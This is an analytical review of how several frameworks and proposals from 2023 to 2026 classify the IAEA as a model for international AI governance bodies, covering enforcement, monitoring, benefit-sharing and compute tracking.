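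Ho and colleagues are just as tentative about monitoring in general. In their paper's abstract, the Governance Organization "possibly" monitors compliance. In the executive summary it "may" do so, and in the main discussion it would "perhaps" do so. An August 2023 summary of the paper joins the tasks with "or", so monitoring becomes one of several things the body could do. A Governance Organization that never monitored anyone would still fit the category, so the IAEA serves as a precedent for a body that might never do any monitoring, which is what the IAEA is best known for.

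Ho and colleagues are cautious because it is harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive monitoring. States may fear that rivals will cheat in secret or that inspectors will take secrets home. They note that negotiations over verification were difficult for chemical weapons and failed for biological ones. But the paper also notes that advanced AI currently needs so much compute that large projects may be fairly easy to track, and that automated tools might allow close inspection of a training run without revealing how it works.

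The IAEA also appears in the scheme through its fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose supply has failed. Ho and colleagues cite the bank as a precedent for the Frontier AI Collaborative, for which they use two sets of models. The first is partnerships such as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which promotes immunisation in poorer countries. The second is bodies that hold a powerful technology and control who gets it. These include the fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority, an international body proposed after the Second World War that would have had a monopoly over nuclear activities.

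The two sets match two purposes. The Collaborative might spread useful AI to people whom companies neglect, or offer a legitimate route to powerful AI for countries that would otherwise race to build their own. The fuel bank suits the second purpose, since its supporters wanted to discourage new enrichment plants. The paper partly identifies a weakness in this comparison when it warns that outsiders may imitate a widely deployed model or copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The fuel bank supplies a measured quantity of uranium, which the recipient cannot copy to make more.

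Ho and colleagues thus split the IAEA's dual mandate between two models, giving promotion to the Collaborative and safeguarding to the Governance Organization. They suggest that countries could get the Collaborative's technology on condition that they join a governance regime, which is close to the bargain in the IAEA's Statute. But when they discuss merging their models, their examples are the Commission with the Safety Project and the Collaborative with the Safety Project. They do not mention merging the Collaborative with the Governance Organization, the combination that would most resemble the IAEA.

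The scheme is coarse when applied to actual proposals. A single footnote lists five sources as discussing or proposing a body like the Governance Organization: OpenAI, The Elders, Guterres, Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, and Rumman Chowdhury, who also co-wrote the paper. Ho and colleagues say they are not arguing for their grouping over others.

### Seven models drawn from the literature

Maas and Villalobos started with existing proposals rather than problems, and asked what kinds of institution people had in mind. They distinguish five approaches to governing AI internationally: letting national laws take effect abroad, applying existing international law, adapting existing institutions, creating new institutions modelled on old ones, and inventing new kinds of institution. Their review mostly concerns the fourth approach, which includes every "IAEA for AI". The choice of precedent therefore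 matters more to their scheme than to one based on problems.

They arrive at seven models, each with its own purpose:

- Scientific consensus: establishing what experts agree on
- Norm-setting: helping states reach political agreement and informal rules
- Coordination: aligning national policies and regulations
- Enforcement: upholding standards or restrictions on a dangerous technology
- Emergency response: giving warning of crises and keeping relations between states stable
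- Joint research: pooling scientific work across countries
- Distribution: sharing a technology or its benefits with those who lack them

The word "function" means something different in each paper. Ho and colleagues use it for a single task, several of which are combined in one institution. Maas and Villalobos use it for the purpose of a whole institutional model, under which they list narrower tasks and mechanisms. Monitoring, for example, is a function for Ho and colleagues, while Maas and Villalobos list it as a possible activity of the coordination model and a mechanism of the enforcement model.

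For each model, *International AI institutions* gives common examples, "underexplored" examples that people seldom mention in connection with AI, proposals for AI bodies of that kind, and criticisms. The version on the Institute for Law & AI's website includes 35 common examples, 24 underexplored ones and 49 proposals. The forum post announcing the paper gives slightly lower figures of more than 33, 22 and 47. The IAEA appears in the same four places in both.

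### Four places for one agency

The IAEA appears under "coordination of policy and regulation" as an example of a regulatory institution, alongside ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force and the International Maritime Organization. The July paper groups it with nearly the same institutions. Institutions in this broad category may regulate a technology in detail, help states carry out agreed policies, harmonise national rules, or certify industries and countries. In some cases they also monitor and enforce compliance.

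Maas and Villalobos call the IAEA "the most prominent example" of an enforcement institution, and single out its Department of Safeguards. Such institutions exist to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of something dangerous or illegal. The mechanisms they list include bans, export-control lists, licences, registers of key materials, and monitoring and verification. These all restrict or track a technology, and none is specifically a penalty for breaking a commitment, although a reader might take "enforcement" to mean punishment. The IAEA is prominent in this category because of its inspectors, since Maas and Villalobos say that people cite it especially when discussing bodies able to monitor and verify.

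Under emergency response, the precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Maas and Villalobos list it, with the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring health emergencies, among examples that nobody had yet used for AI. This placement is therefore their own suggestion, while the other placements record how people already talked about the IAEA. One proposal in the review is similar, though, since Simon Chesterman's agency would give early notification of emergencies.

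Maas and Villalobos place the fuel bank under distribution of benefits and access, as the July paper does. They separate institutions that offer benefits freely, such as Gavi, from those that attach conditions because someone could misuse what they distribute. The fuel bank is their example of the conditional kind.

The same chapter includes a proposal by Stafford and Trager that draws on another part of the IAEA. They argue that when one country clearly leads in AI and others have little hope of catching up, both sides can gain from a deal to share technology, because the leader keeps its lead and the others get access without having to race. An institution would have to carry out the deal, and they compare its work to that of the IAEA's Global Nuclear Safety and Security Network, which passes knowledge from countries with mature nuclear programmes to newcomers. Like the fuel bank, the network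 does not inspect reactors.

### Where the individual proposals went

In their chapter on enforcement, Maas and Villalobos remark that a significant part of the literature refers to some sort of "IAEA for AI". The chapter also covers most of the proposals explicitly modeled on the IAEA, including the authority that OpenAI called for in May 2023. OpenAI's text is explicit about monitoring but ambiguous about penalties, so the enforcement label fits if enforcement includes inspection, but is doubtful if it requires a penalty.

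Reinmar Nindler's proposal is a much clearer case. It called for an International Enforcement Agency for safe AI research and development, which would support a treaty and draft safety protocols. In extreme cases, the UN Security Council could back the agency with force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Nindler cited the IAEA and its inspections, as well as the body that prepares for a global ban on nuclear tests.

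Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency is harder to place in one category. Its red line would be the weaponisation of AI, which Chesterman takes to include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and, more broadly, systems that might become uncontrollable. The agency would respond to violations in graduated steps, but it would also write safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI, share information about such systems, and warn of emergencies. It would borrow its form of government from the IAEA, where a small board continuously oversees the agency's work instead of leaving this to an annual conference of all members. Maas and Villalobos list the proposal only under enforcement, although its standards would suit the coordination model and its warnings the emergency model.

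Marcus and Reuel's proposal was placed in a different category. Their article *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published by *The Economist* in April 2023, raises worries that include cybercrime and a flood of misinformation before the American election of 2024. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* quotes them as asking for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, supported by governments, technology companies, universities and society at large. It would seek technical and governance solutions collaboratively.

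Maas and Villalobos describe this agency as convening experts and developing tools, and place it under political consensus-building and norm-setting. The proposal's wording supports this classification, since it includes nothing like an inspection. But Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, reported that the article suggested the IAEA as a possible model, with ICAO as "a softer kind of model". The review does not place the IAEA itself under norm-setting, so it classifies the proposal differently from one of its models.

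One short statement by The Elders received two labels. They called for a new global architecture, modeled on the IAEA and the NPT, to manage AI "within robust safety protocols". They wanted a country to request, through the UN General Assembly, that the International Law Commission draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. They also said poorer countries must share in AI's benefits.

Maas and Villalobos classify the safety agency under enforcement. They also list an institution "analogous to the IAEA" under distribution of benefits, where it would guarantee poorer countries their share. This second entry involves some interpretation, because the Elders name the IAEA in connection with safety protocols and mention benefits two sentences later without naming it. But the Elders then say that no existing agency could do "all this", which suggests that they had one body in mind for both tasks.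 The enforcement label also needs a generous reading, because their statement does not mention inspections or penalties.

Maas and Villalobos also place the July paper's Governance Organization in two categories. Under coordination, they describe it as a body that sets standards and helps with implementation. Under enforcement, they write that it could monitor compliance through self-reporting, checks on jurisdictions, or inspections of large data centres. The "could" is faithful to the July paper, but it means that the enforcement classification rests on a task the organization's designers considered optional.

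Some of the proposals under coordination have stronger penalties than those under enforcement. Robert Trager and colleagues' International AI Organisation would certify countries, and other countries would raise trade barriers against any that failed certification. Chowdhury's global body could order changes to a generative AI system or halt its use. Proposals with real sanctions therefore appear in both chapters.

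The names of the proposed bodies are little help in classifying them. Trager's organisation has the same name as one proposed earlier by Erdélyi and Goldsmith, a forum that would discuss policy and write non-binding rules. The review classifies that forum under norm-setting. The initials IAIA are used for Chesterman's agency, for an agency proposed by Guest with on-site inspections and monitoring built into chips, and for an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

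| Precedent or proposal | Category in Ho and colleagues | Category in Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA as a whole | Governance Organization | Coordination; enforcement, especially its Department of Safeguards |
| IAEA fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits |
| Convention on nuclear accident notification, 1986 | Not placed | Emergency response |
| ICAO | Governance Organization | Coordination |
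| Atomic Development Authority | Frontier AI Collaborative | Enforcement; joint research |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Governance Organization | Enforcement |
| Marcus and Reuel | Governance Organization | Norm-setting |
| The Elders | Governance Organization | Enforcement; distribution of benefits |
| Chowdhury | Governance Organization | Coordination |
| Guterres, June 2023 | Governance Organization | Not placed |
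| Nindler | Not placed | Enforcement |
| Chesterman | Not placed | Enforcement |
| Governance Organization of Ho and colleagues | Their own model | Coordination; enforcement |

The two schemes classify precedents in fairly similar ways. Both treat the fuel bank as a means of distributing a technology, and both group the IAEA as a whole with ICAO, though the review also puts the IAEA under enforcement. The schemes differ much more over proposals. The July paper puts four proposals in a single category, while the review spreads them across norm-setting, coordination, enforcement and distribution. Part of this difference arises because the July paper has only one category for all rulemaking, so a forum and an inspectorate are classified together.

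Between them, the two papers give three different labels to the Atomic Development Authority, which was never created, so the IAEA is not the only body with multiple labels. But ICAO, which has one main line of work, is classified the same way in both.

### Objections that follow the category

Maas and Villalobos group criticisms by model, so the objections they list for an IAEA for AI depend on which model they place it under. Under enforcement, they note that many critics attack the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, "whether fairly or not". Kaushik and Korda, for example, liken indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. Drexel and Depp argue that even if IAEA-style oversight of AI were technically possible, such intense oversight would be prohibitively hard for countries to negotiate. Howard fears that central control over frontier AI would strengthen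 the leading companies and anyone willing to steal their models. Sepasspour and Law point out that the IAEA took decades to acquire its present inspection powers.

Stewart makes a different criticism, accepting the IAEA as a model but rejecting the part of it that people usually choose to copy. Stewart doubts that anyone can safeguard AI systems as the IAEA safeguards nuclear material, and recommends looking instead at the agency's advisory missions on physical protection, in which it independently assesses how well prepared a country's regulators are. This kind of help fits better under coordination than enforcement, so if Stewart is right, the "IAEA for AI" is a reasonable idea that most people have put in the wrong category.

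The objections to the other kinds of body are milder and more practical. Coordinating bodies would find it hard to write standards fast enough and to persuade states to adopt them. Emergency bodies may act only after a dangerous system is already in use. Bodies that distribute access may spread a dangerous technology while doing little for the countries they are meant to help. Veale and others add that "AI for Good" projects often invite poorer countries to take part without giving them the resources to do so meaningfully. The case against inspecting data centres has little bearing on a fuel bank or an accident hotline, so critics of the analogy, like its supporters, need to specify which part they mean.

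### Vague proposals and hybrid institutions

Maas and Villalobos conclude that proposals are vague "most of the time" and fail to develop the specific attributes that an institution would need. Their own labels therefore vary in reliability. They could classify Nindler's agency from a description of its treaty, protocols and ultimate sanction, but they had only a few sentences for The Elders' proposal, and the labels in the review do not show this difference.

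They also ask whether some of their categories should be combined. Governing advanced AI may require many functions, they write, which could call for hybrid institutions "with a dual mandate, like the IAEA". They leave the question to future research but sketch four combinations. An "integrated regulator" would combine coordination with monitoring and verification. A "centralized control" institution would combine export controls and non-proliferation with control over access, and perhaps with monitoring. A third would combine scientific research with the sharing of its benefits, and a fourth would combine various kinds of consensus-building with emergency response. The real IAEA overlaps with both the regulator and the control institution but matches neither, because it also trains scientists and supplies equipment.

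In *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a talk given the following April, Maas (2024) recommended combining the best features of several models instead of copying one, and warned against basing an institution's goals on "thin analogies". The slides cite research by Reinsberg and Westerwinter, who found that states creating a new organisation tend to model it on older ones with similar members and tasks. Imitation reduces uncertainty and makes the new body cheaper to set up. By that account, diplomats might well choose the IAEA as a model even if nobody had shown that it suited AI.

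### How four places became one

The same slides keep the seven models but give each only a few past examples, and they list the IAEA under two models instead of four. It is no longer listed under coordination, where the World Trade Organization, ICAO and the maritime body remain, or under emergency response, where the only example is the Financial Stability Board. Its fuel bank is still listed under distribution of benefits, and the IAEA is now the only past example under enforcement.

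Maas similarly lists the July paper's Governance Organization only as a "restrictions-enforcing institution", although the paper describes a body that would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. A later slide gives the IAEA and ICAO as examples of a strong enforcement mechanism that states accept. Slides have to be brief, and the full review with the other entries was available, but the slides make the IAEA look much more like an enforcement body than the review does.

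*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the risks of restricting access to AI models, simplifies further. Its summary of the review accurately lists the IAEA as one of the most common examples of the enforcement model, but omits the other places where the review puts it. Elsewhere, the paper credits the IAEA with verification and adds that enforcing international agreements remains difficult when political tensions are high. Its proposed AI institution would borrow from what the paper calls the IAEA's "enforcement architecture" and would first respond to a breach by requiring remediation and increasing monitoring.

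## How later frameworks classify it

After 2023, many researchers and officials stopped looking for a single institution to govern AI and began sorting precedents by the jobs that might be divided among several institutions. Such a framework can cite the IAEA as a precedent for more than one job, and the two most detailed frameworks of 2024 both did. Frameworks from 2025 and 2026 tend to cover the agency in a sentence or a table row and explain their labels less.

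### Access and security in the Carnegie framework

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), Klein and Patrick predict that AI will get a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping international arrangements with different members and no single institution in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and clubs of large economies. They wrote that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after OpenAI's proposal, but the idea survived in Altman's speeches and articles of 2026.

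Klein and Patrick drew four functions from existing proposals: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulation, sharing access and benefits, and promoting collective security. As in the review by Maas and Villalobos, a function is a broad purpose that can include many separate tasks. For each function, they name models from other fields and explain where those models fall short.

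They see two templates for spreading AI to poorer countries. One comes from global health. Gavi and the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, help countries pay for medicines and leave governments considerable freedom in running their programmes. The other comes from nuclear energy, where access is conditional. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to sharing equipment, materials and knowledge, but transfers depend on safeguards that meet IAEA standards.

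The IAEA belongs in this category because it helps to run the conditional system. Klein and Patrick mention four of its activities: the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which has raised money outside the regular budget since 2010; COMPASS, a programme begun in 2020 to help states carry out safeguards; the fuel bank; and the Global Nuclear Safety and Security Network. These activities are mixed in kind. COMPASS, for example, is a form of aid, but it teaches states to keep the records and meet the obligations that inspectors check. The main precedent is the treaty rather than the agency, which supplies the means of carrying it out.

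Klein and Patrick expect AI to fall between the two templates, with milder conditions than nuclear energy has, because nuclear energy is more clearly linked to a catastrophic weapon. They also doubt that strict conditions would hold. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both restricted nuclear supplies, so a country that disliked the terms had no alternative. A country that disliked American terms for AI might turn to China, which has long offered development finance with few political conditions.

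Klein and Patrick discuss the IAEA again under collective security, in a subsection headed "IAEA-Type Organization". They call the agency the most frequently cited model for dealing with AI's security risks. Here they base the classification on its inspections, its reports to the Security Council and its membership of 178 states. They consider its record of exposing violations impressive overall, despite North Korea. They also say that the agency, established in 1957, was designed in part to make sure that its members complied with the NPT. However, that treaty opened for signature eleven years later, so the agency acquired this task after its founding.

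Besides the objections about access, Klein and Patrick argue that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and a programme so large that even a government would struggle to hide it, while most of what goes into AI, apart from the most advanced chips, spreads easily. Private companies do most of the development and have little commercial reason to slow down, so any copy of the IAEA and NPT would have to spell out the companies' legal duties. AI also has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, the knowledge that each side could destroy the other, which eventually pushed the two superpowers towards arms control. Instead of a treaty, Klein and Patrick suggest codes of conduct and confidence-building measures like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

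The exception for advanced chips is important because Belfield's proposal depends on it. Klein and Patrick discuss chips under a separate model, based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of 48 states that coordinate their nuclear exports. Their IAEA model therefore looks weaker than Belfield's, in which exporters would withhold chips from any state that failed to satisfy the inspectors. Export controls also have problems, however. Klein and Patrick point out that Western governments would have to restrain China while somehow giving it a reason to behave responsibly, and that limits on models and algorithms would be harder to enforce than limits on chips.

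Klein and Patrick's most surprising omission is the IAEA's work on standards. The IAEA writes safety standards that many countries adopt, but they mainly discuss ICAO and the International Maritime Organization as models for this function. They mention the IAEA only as an existing agency that has started to work on uses of AI in its own field. They also put monitoring and verification under standards, citing ICAO's audits, the peer reviews of the UN Human Rights Council and national reporting under the Paris Agreement. Monitoring therefore falls under standards when it means audits of national rules, self-reporting or peer review, and under security when inspectors look for diversion to weapons.

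Klein and Patrick also leave out the agency's role in nuclear accidents. They draw their examples for crisis response from finance, public health and asteroid tracking. A few months earlier, Maas and Villalobos had suggested the 1986 convention on accident notification for the same purpose.

### The agency that the United Nations did not recommend

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, had a more practical reason to consider the analogy. Secretary-General Guterres, who appointed the group, had cited the IAEA twice in 2023, and the group's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

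The group published an interim report that December. The United Nations' press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), described the report's central proposal as seven functions for international governance, including scanning the horizon for risks and helping countries cooperate on data, computing capacity and talent. The experts wanted to decide which functions were needed before arguing about which institution to copy. Between the interim and final reports, Klein and Patrick complained that the group and others had listed many analogies but seldom examined any in detail.

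In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the United Nations experts declined to recommend an agency. After consultations around the world, they concluded that the case for a body with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". They found little interest among member states in an expensive new organisation. They instead proposed a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, and a framework for training data. The General Assembly has since agreed to establish the panel and the dialogue.

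The experts wrote that states might have to consider a stronger institution with all four powers if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated". Possible triggers included the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence, which the experts did not see in the systems of 2024. They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, so they proposed that experts monitor the risks. Monitoring would give governments earlier notice but would not shorten the years that a treaty usually takes to negotiate.

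They then listed six functions that a future agency might have:

- Developing safety standards and norms
- Monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights
- Receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse
- Verifying that states comply with international obligations
- Coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm
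- Promoting cooperation on peaceful uses

The experts wrote that these could draw on the IAEA, ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, CERN, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. They did not specify which precedent fits which function. The IAEA does some version of nearly everything on the list, but it has little to do with remedies for harm. The list omits enforcement, although the experts had just named it as a power that a stronger institution might need.

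A separate discussion of lessons from past institutions gives clearer labels. It draws four lessons and uses the IAEA for two of them. For monitoring and responding to severe risks, the United Nations experts pair the agency with the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 to watch for dangers to the financial system. The IAEA contributes the example of safeguards, which combine comprehensive agreements signed by 182 states, inspections, and the threat of Security Council action. For sharing access to research and its benefits, the experts pair the IAEA with CERN. They say this is because states comply with safeguards in exchange for the agency's help in using nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

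The IAEA is again missing from the lesson about standards, where the examples are ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force. The experts also describe these two bodies as the ones that penalize rule-breakers, ICAO through access to markets and the Task Force by damaging reputations. They say the IAEA offers "perhaps the most visible censure".

Maas and Villalobos had classified these bodies in almost the opposite way to the UN, listing ICAO and the Task Force under coordination and calling the IAEA the most prominent example of enforcement. The UN's classification is easier to defend if enforcement means imposing a penalty. According to Klein and Patrick, all ICAO members are expected to close their airspace to an airline that has broken the rules, whereas North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors led mainly to a resolution and the loss of some technical aid.

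The experts were cautious about the nuclear comparison as a whole. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of what is needed. AI is an "amorphous term", and its strongest capabilities are spread across industry and governments. The bargain behind the IAEA concerned weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the experts expected AI weapons to be neither. This objection applies far more to inspection than to sharing, and the experts recommended a fund and a training network while putting off the inspectorate.

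The experts preferred CERN to the IAEA as a model for pooling resources, because an early plan to pool nuclear fuel "did not work out as planned". That plan was for a general pool, whereas the IAEA's present fuel bank is an emergency reserve. The experts do not mention the bank in this discussion. Their view therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Klein and Patrick and with Ho and colleagues, who all cite the bank as a precedent for sharing AI.

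Their recommendations did borrow one practice from the IAEA. States would use the new policy dialogue to share information about AI incidents, much as they use the agency to reassure one another about nuclear safety and security. The dialogue would have no inspectors and no power to compel anyone to report.

### Works that list functions without choosing a label

Some later works borrow individual functions from the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, lists five functions that supporters derive from the agency's experience: promoting safe use, establishing standards, conducting technical research, performing safeguards and facilitating cooperation. The list does not include enforcement. The review cites five works together for this list, including a 2024 paper by de Castris and Thomas, so readers cannot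 tell from it which functions come from which work.

The review also cites de Castris and Thomas, again with others, for the idea of combining functions from several precedents in a hybrid or a network of institutions. That puts them closer to the UN experts than to people who want one agency built on one model. According to the review, most analyses stress the limits of the IAEA model as well as its uses.

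Microsoft's 2024 study started from international institutions instead of categories. Microsoft invited experts who had studied these institutions or worked in them to a one-day workshop, where they discussed the missions, functions and evolution of bodies including the IAEA, ICAO, CERN, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board. A study that starts from institutions can describe everything the IAEA does, and how that has changed, without deciding which category it belongs to. But somebody designing an AI agency then has to work out which parts are relevant.

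### The agency and its treaties as one unit

Other frameworks merge the IAEA with the agreements around it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for preventing any training run above an agreed amount of computation. It would involve modifying chips to make large unauthorised runs very difficult, tracking chips and their buyers through the supply chain, and limiting production and exports by law.

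Each of these measures has to pass through three stages, which the paper compares to parts of a tax system. Governance sets the rules, as a tax code does. Enforcement makes people comply, either in advance, like withholding tax from wages, or afterwards, like collecting unpaid tax. Verification checks what happened, like an audit. The paper argues that each stage needs the others, because people ignore rules that nobody enforces, enforcement without checks invites cheating, and auditors without clear rules cannot tell what counts as a breach.

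These distinctions are sharper than in most frameworks, but the paper's summary names "the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime (NPT/IAEA)" as a single precedent. It also lists the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspectorate, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate exports of arms and related technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues say these precedents together show how legal instruments, verification systems and cooperation between institutions can govern a dangerous technology.

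Their own scheme would put the treaty and the agency in different categories. The NPT belongs to governance because it sets the main rule, that states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them. The agency's safeguards belong to verification. The IAEA's ledgers of nuclear material also have a close counterpart in the global chip registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

The IAEA's enforcement role is less obvious because the framework's definition of enforcement includes prevention. The IAEA has few penalties, but it refuses assistance to any project whose government will not accept safeguards, and that refusal counts as preventive enforcement under this definition. The combined name is reasonable shorthand for a regime, but it doesn't show which parts a reader should copy.

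The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also presents the agency together with its treaties, under the heading "Nuclear Safety". The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, compares AI with five fields: nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping. It describes the IAEA as combining "rigorous inspections" with technical assistance, and concludes that governance can be "both coercive and cooperative". For AI, it has in mind credible ways to check compliance and a better capacity to respond to emergencies.

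The conference's table uses the heading "nuclear safety", although the IAEA classes inspections under safeguards. Under that heading, the table puts preventing proliferation first, followed by the safe operation of nuclear plants and the reporting of accidents. Of the four agreements it lists, only the NPT is about weapons. The others are the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the two accident conventions that followed Chernobyl. Translation may explain the heading, since Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety and security, and the report's writing group came mainly from institutions in Beijing.

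"Technical assistance" also has a narrower meaning here than the phrase suggests. The report's footnote for it cites the convention on assistance after a nuclear accident, not the technical cooperation that supports peaceful projects. The documents cited for inspection and assistance therefore concern inspection and emergency aid, although the description resembles the dual mandate.

### How a label narrows in citation

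Several of these works cite one another, and the citations omit details of the IAEA's role. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Vinicius Santana Gomes, April 2026) keeps only the enforcement label from Maas and Villalobos. Similarly, it cites Klein and Patrick only for the bargain in the NPT, which is accurate but leaves out their section on collective security, where they discuss the IAEA by name and explain why it may be a poor model for AI.

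Maas and Villalobos, like Klein and Patrick, placed the agency, or its fuel bank, among both enforcers and distributors. A reader who relied on these two citations would conclude that the first pair saw the agency only as an enforcer and the second only as a distributor.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Klein and Patrick for nearly the opposite half of their paper. It groups them with works it describes as using nuclear models for setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, implementing safeguards and facilitating verification, but does not mention sharing access. The description may fit the group as a whole, but it only partly fits Klein and Patrick, because their main models for standards were the aviation and shipping bodies.

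Later summaries can also describe a proposal's powers more strongly than the original did. In May 2023 OpenAI proposed an authority that could "test for compliance with safety standards". Klein and Patrick summarize this as an authority that would "enforce safety standards". Their summary is defensible because OpenAI also included a power to restrict deployment. But a researcher who coded the proposal from the summary would record enforcement as explicitly stated, while the original supports "implied" at most.

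Gomes's own account of the IAEA is much fuller than his citations. He explains that the agency plans routine inspections according to the type of facility and how much material it handles, and adds special inspections when needed. In his similar system for AI, chips would automatically record how much computation a training run used, and officials would look more closely if the records were late or did not match the declared work, or if a run crossed an agreed threshold.

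Penalties come only at the end of this process. A developer that kept breaking the rules would lose its certification, and serious cases would go to a separate multilateral body. Gomes also notes that states, not the IAEA, apply export controls. Most of what he borrows from the agency is therefore monitoring, although he introduces it with a citation that lists it under enforcement. He also mentions a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, with talks between the United States and China to set it up by 2028. The proposal is based on a new "Grand Bargain", which restores the exchange of benefits for restraint that the enforcement label leaves out.

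None of these citations is a serious mistake. An author who needs one precedent for enforcement has no reason to list the other categories a source placed it in. But a short citation can mislead later readers who take it for the source's whole view.

| Framework | Year | Label given to the IAEA | Part of the IAEA behind the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | 2024 | Sharing access and benefits | Assistance, fuel bank and knowledge network, with safeguards as a condition |
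| Carnegie Endowment | 2024 | Collective security | Inspections and reports to the Security Council |
| United Nations advisory body, final report | 2024 | Monitoring and responding to severe risks | Comprehensive safeguards and the threat of Security Council action |
| United Nations advisory body, final report | 2024 | Access to research and its benefits | Technical assistance in return for safeguards |
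| *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* | 2025 | No single label; a source of five functions | Safe use, standards, research, safeguards and cooperation |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | Non-proliferation regime, jointly with the NPT | Not separated from the treaty; safeguards fit best |
| World Internet Conference | 2025 | Nuclear safety | Inspections, accident conventions and emergency assistance |
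| *The Open-Weight Paradox*, citing Maas and Villalobos | 2026 | Enforcement | Not specified in the citation |
| *The Open-Weight Paradox*, its own model | 2026 | Multilateral oversight of dual-use technology | Material accounting, inspections and referral of serious breaches |

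## Sorting rules that produce different labels

Two people can agree on every fact about the IAEA and still label it differently because they use different sorting rules. Four choices matter most, each with more than one sensible answer: what kind of thing they label, whether it can have more than one label, how narrow the categories are, and whether "enforcement" includes monitoring.

### Four choices behind a label

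A label can describe a precedent, a proposal or a single function. As a precedent, the IAEA is classified by its whole record, which includes promotional work, whereas OpenAI's proposal of May 2023 explicitly asks only for monitoring. A researcher who gives OpenAI's proposed authority the same label as the IAEA therefore credits it with a function that OpenAI never mentioned. *International AI Institutions* avoids this mistake with Marcus and Reuel's proposed agency, which it classifies by what the proposal asks for rather than by the institutions it is modelled on.

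If each institution can have only one label, coders have to make a choice that the facts don't settle. Someone who had to put the IAEA in one of the review's seven categories might pick enforcement, since the review calls the agency the most prominent example of that category. Someone who counted clauses in the Statute would pick distribution of benefits, because four of the seven tasks in Article III are promotional. If an institution can have several labels, coders instead have to decide how minor a task can be and still justify a label. For example, only the review puts the IAEA under emergency response, based on the 1986 convention on accident notification.

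The number of categories also affects the result, because finer categories spread the same agency's work across more labels. Ho and colleagues first divide their eight functions into two broad groups, one for research, development and diffusion and the other for rulemaking and enforcement, and the IAEA has work in both. It also appears under two of their four model institutions and four of the review's seven, and it does some version of seven of the eight functions.

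According to *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013), a useful scheme should be concise enough to remember and apply but robust enough to separate things that differ, and these aims can conflict. Ho and colleagues' four institutions are easy to remember, but sorting by them puts Marcus and Reuel's collaborative agency in the same category as OpenAI's inspectorate. The review's seven categories separate the two but produce more borderline cases.

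The definition of "enforcement" also greatly affects how proposals are labeled. Of the seven proposals coded earlier that name the IAEA, five propose an enforcement body, at least by implication, if enforcement includes monitoring. Only three do if it means penalties alone, and only one does if the text must state the penalty explicitly.

### Exclusive categories and ideal types

Whether a double label is a mistake depends on the classification scheme. Social scientists often want categories to be mutually exclusive, so that nothing belongs in two, and collectively exhaustive, so that everything belongs somewhere. Nickerson and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a taxonomy, which has one or more dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics. Every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For example, a taxonomy of institutions might classify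 each one's membership as global or regional and its powers as binding or advisory.

Categories need to be mutually exclusive only within a dimension, so an institution with two tasks causes no problem if the tasks belong to different dimensions. Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012), in *Putting Typologies to Work*, give an example from the economist Albert Hirschman, who described three responses to a declining organisation: exit, voice and loyalty. Hirschman later pointed out that these overlap, because people can complain and then either leave or stay. Collier and colleagues fix this by splitting the scheme into two dimensions, one for whether people leave or stay and one for whether they complain.

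The same repair works for the IAEA if one dimension records whether a body checks compliance and the other whether it distributes the technology.

| | Distributes the technology or its benefits | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks compliance** | IAEA; Belfield's International AI Agency; Guterres's entity of July 2023 | OpenAI's authority of May 2023; Financial Action Task Force |
| **Does not** | Gavi, the vaccine partnership | Marcus and Reuel's agency; Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |

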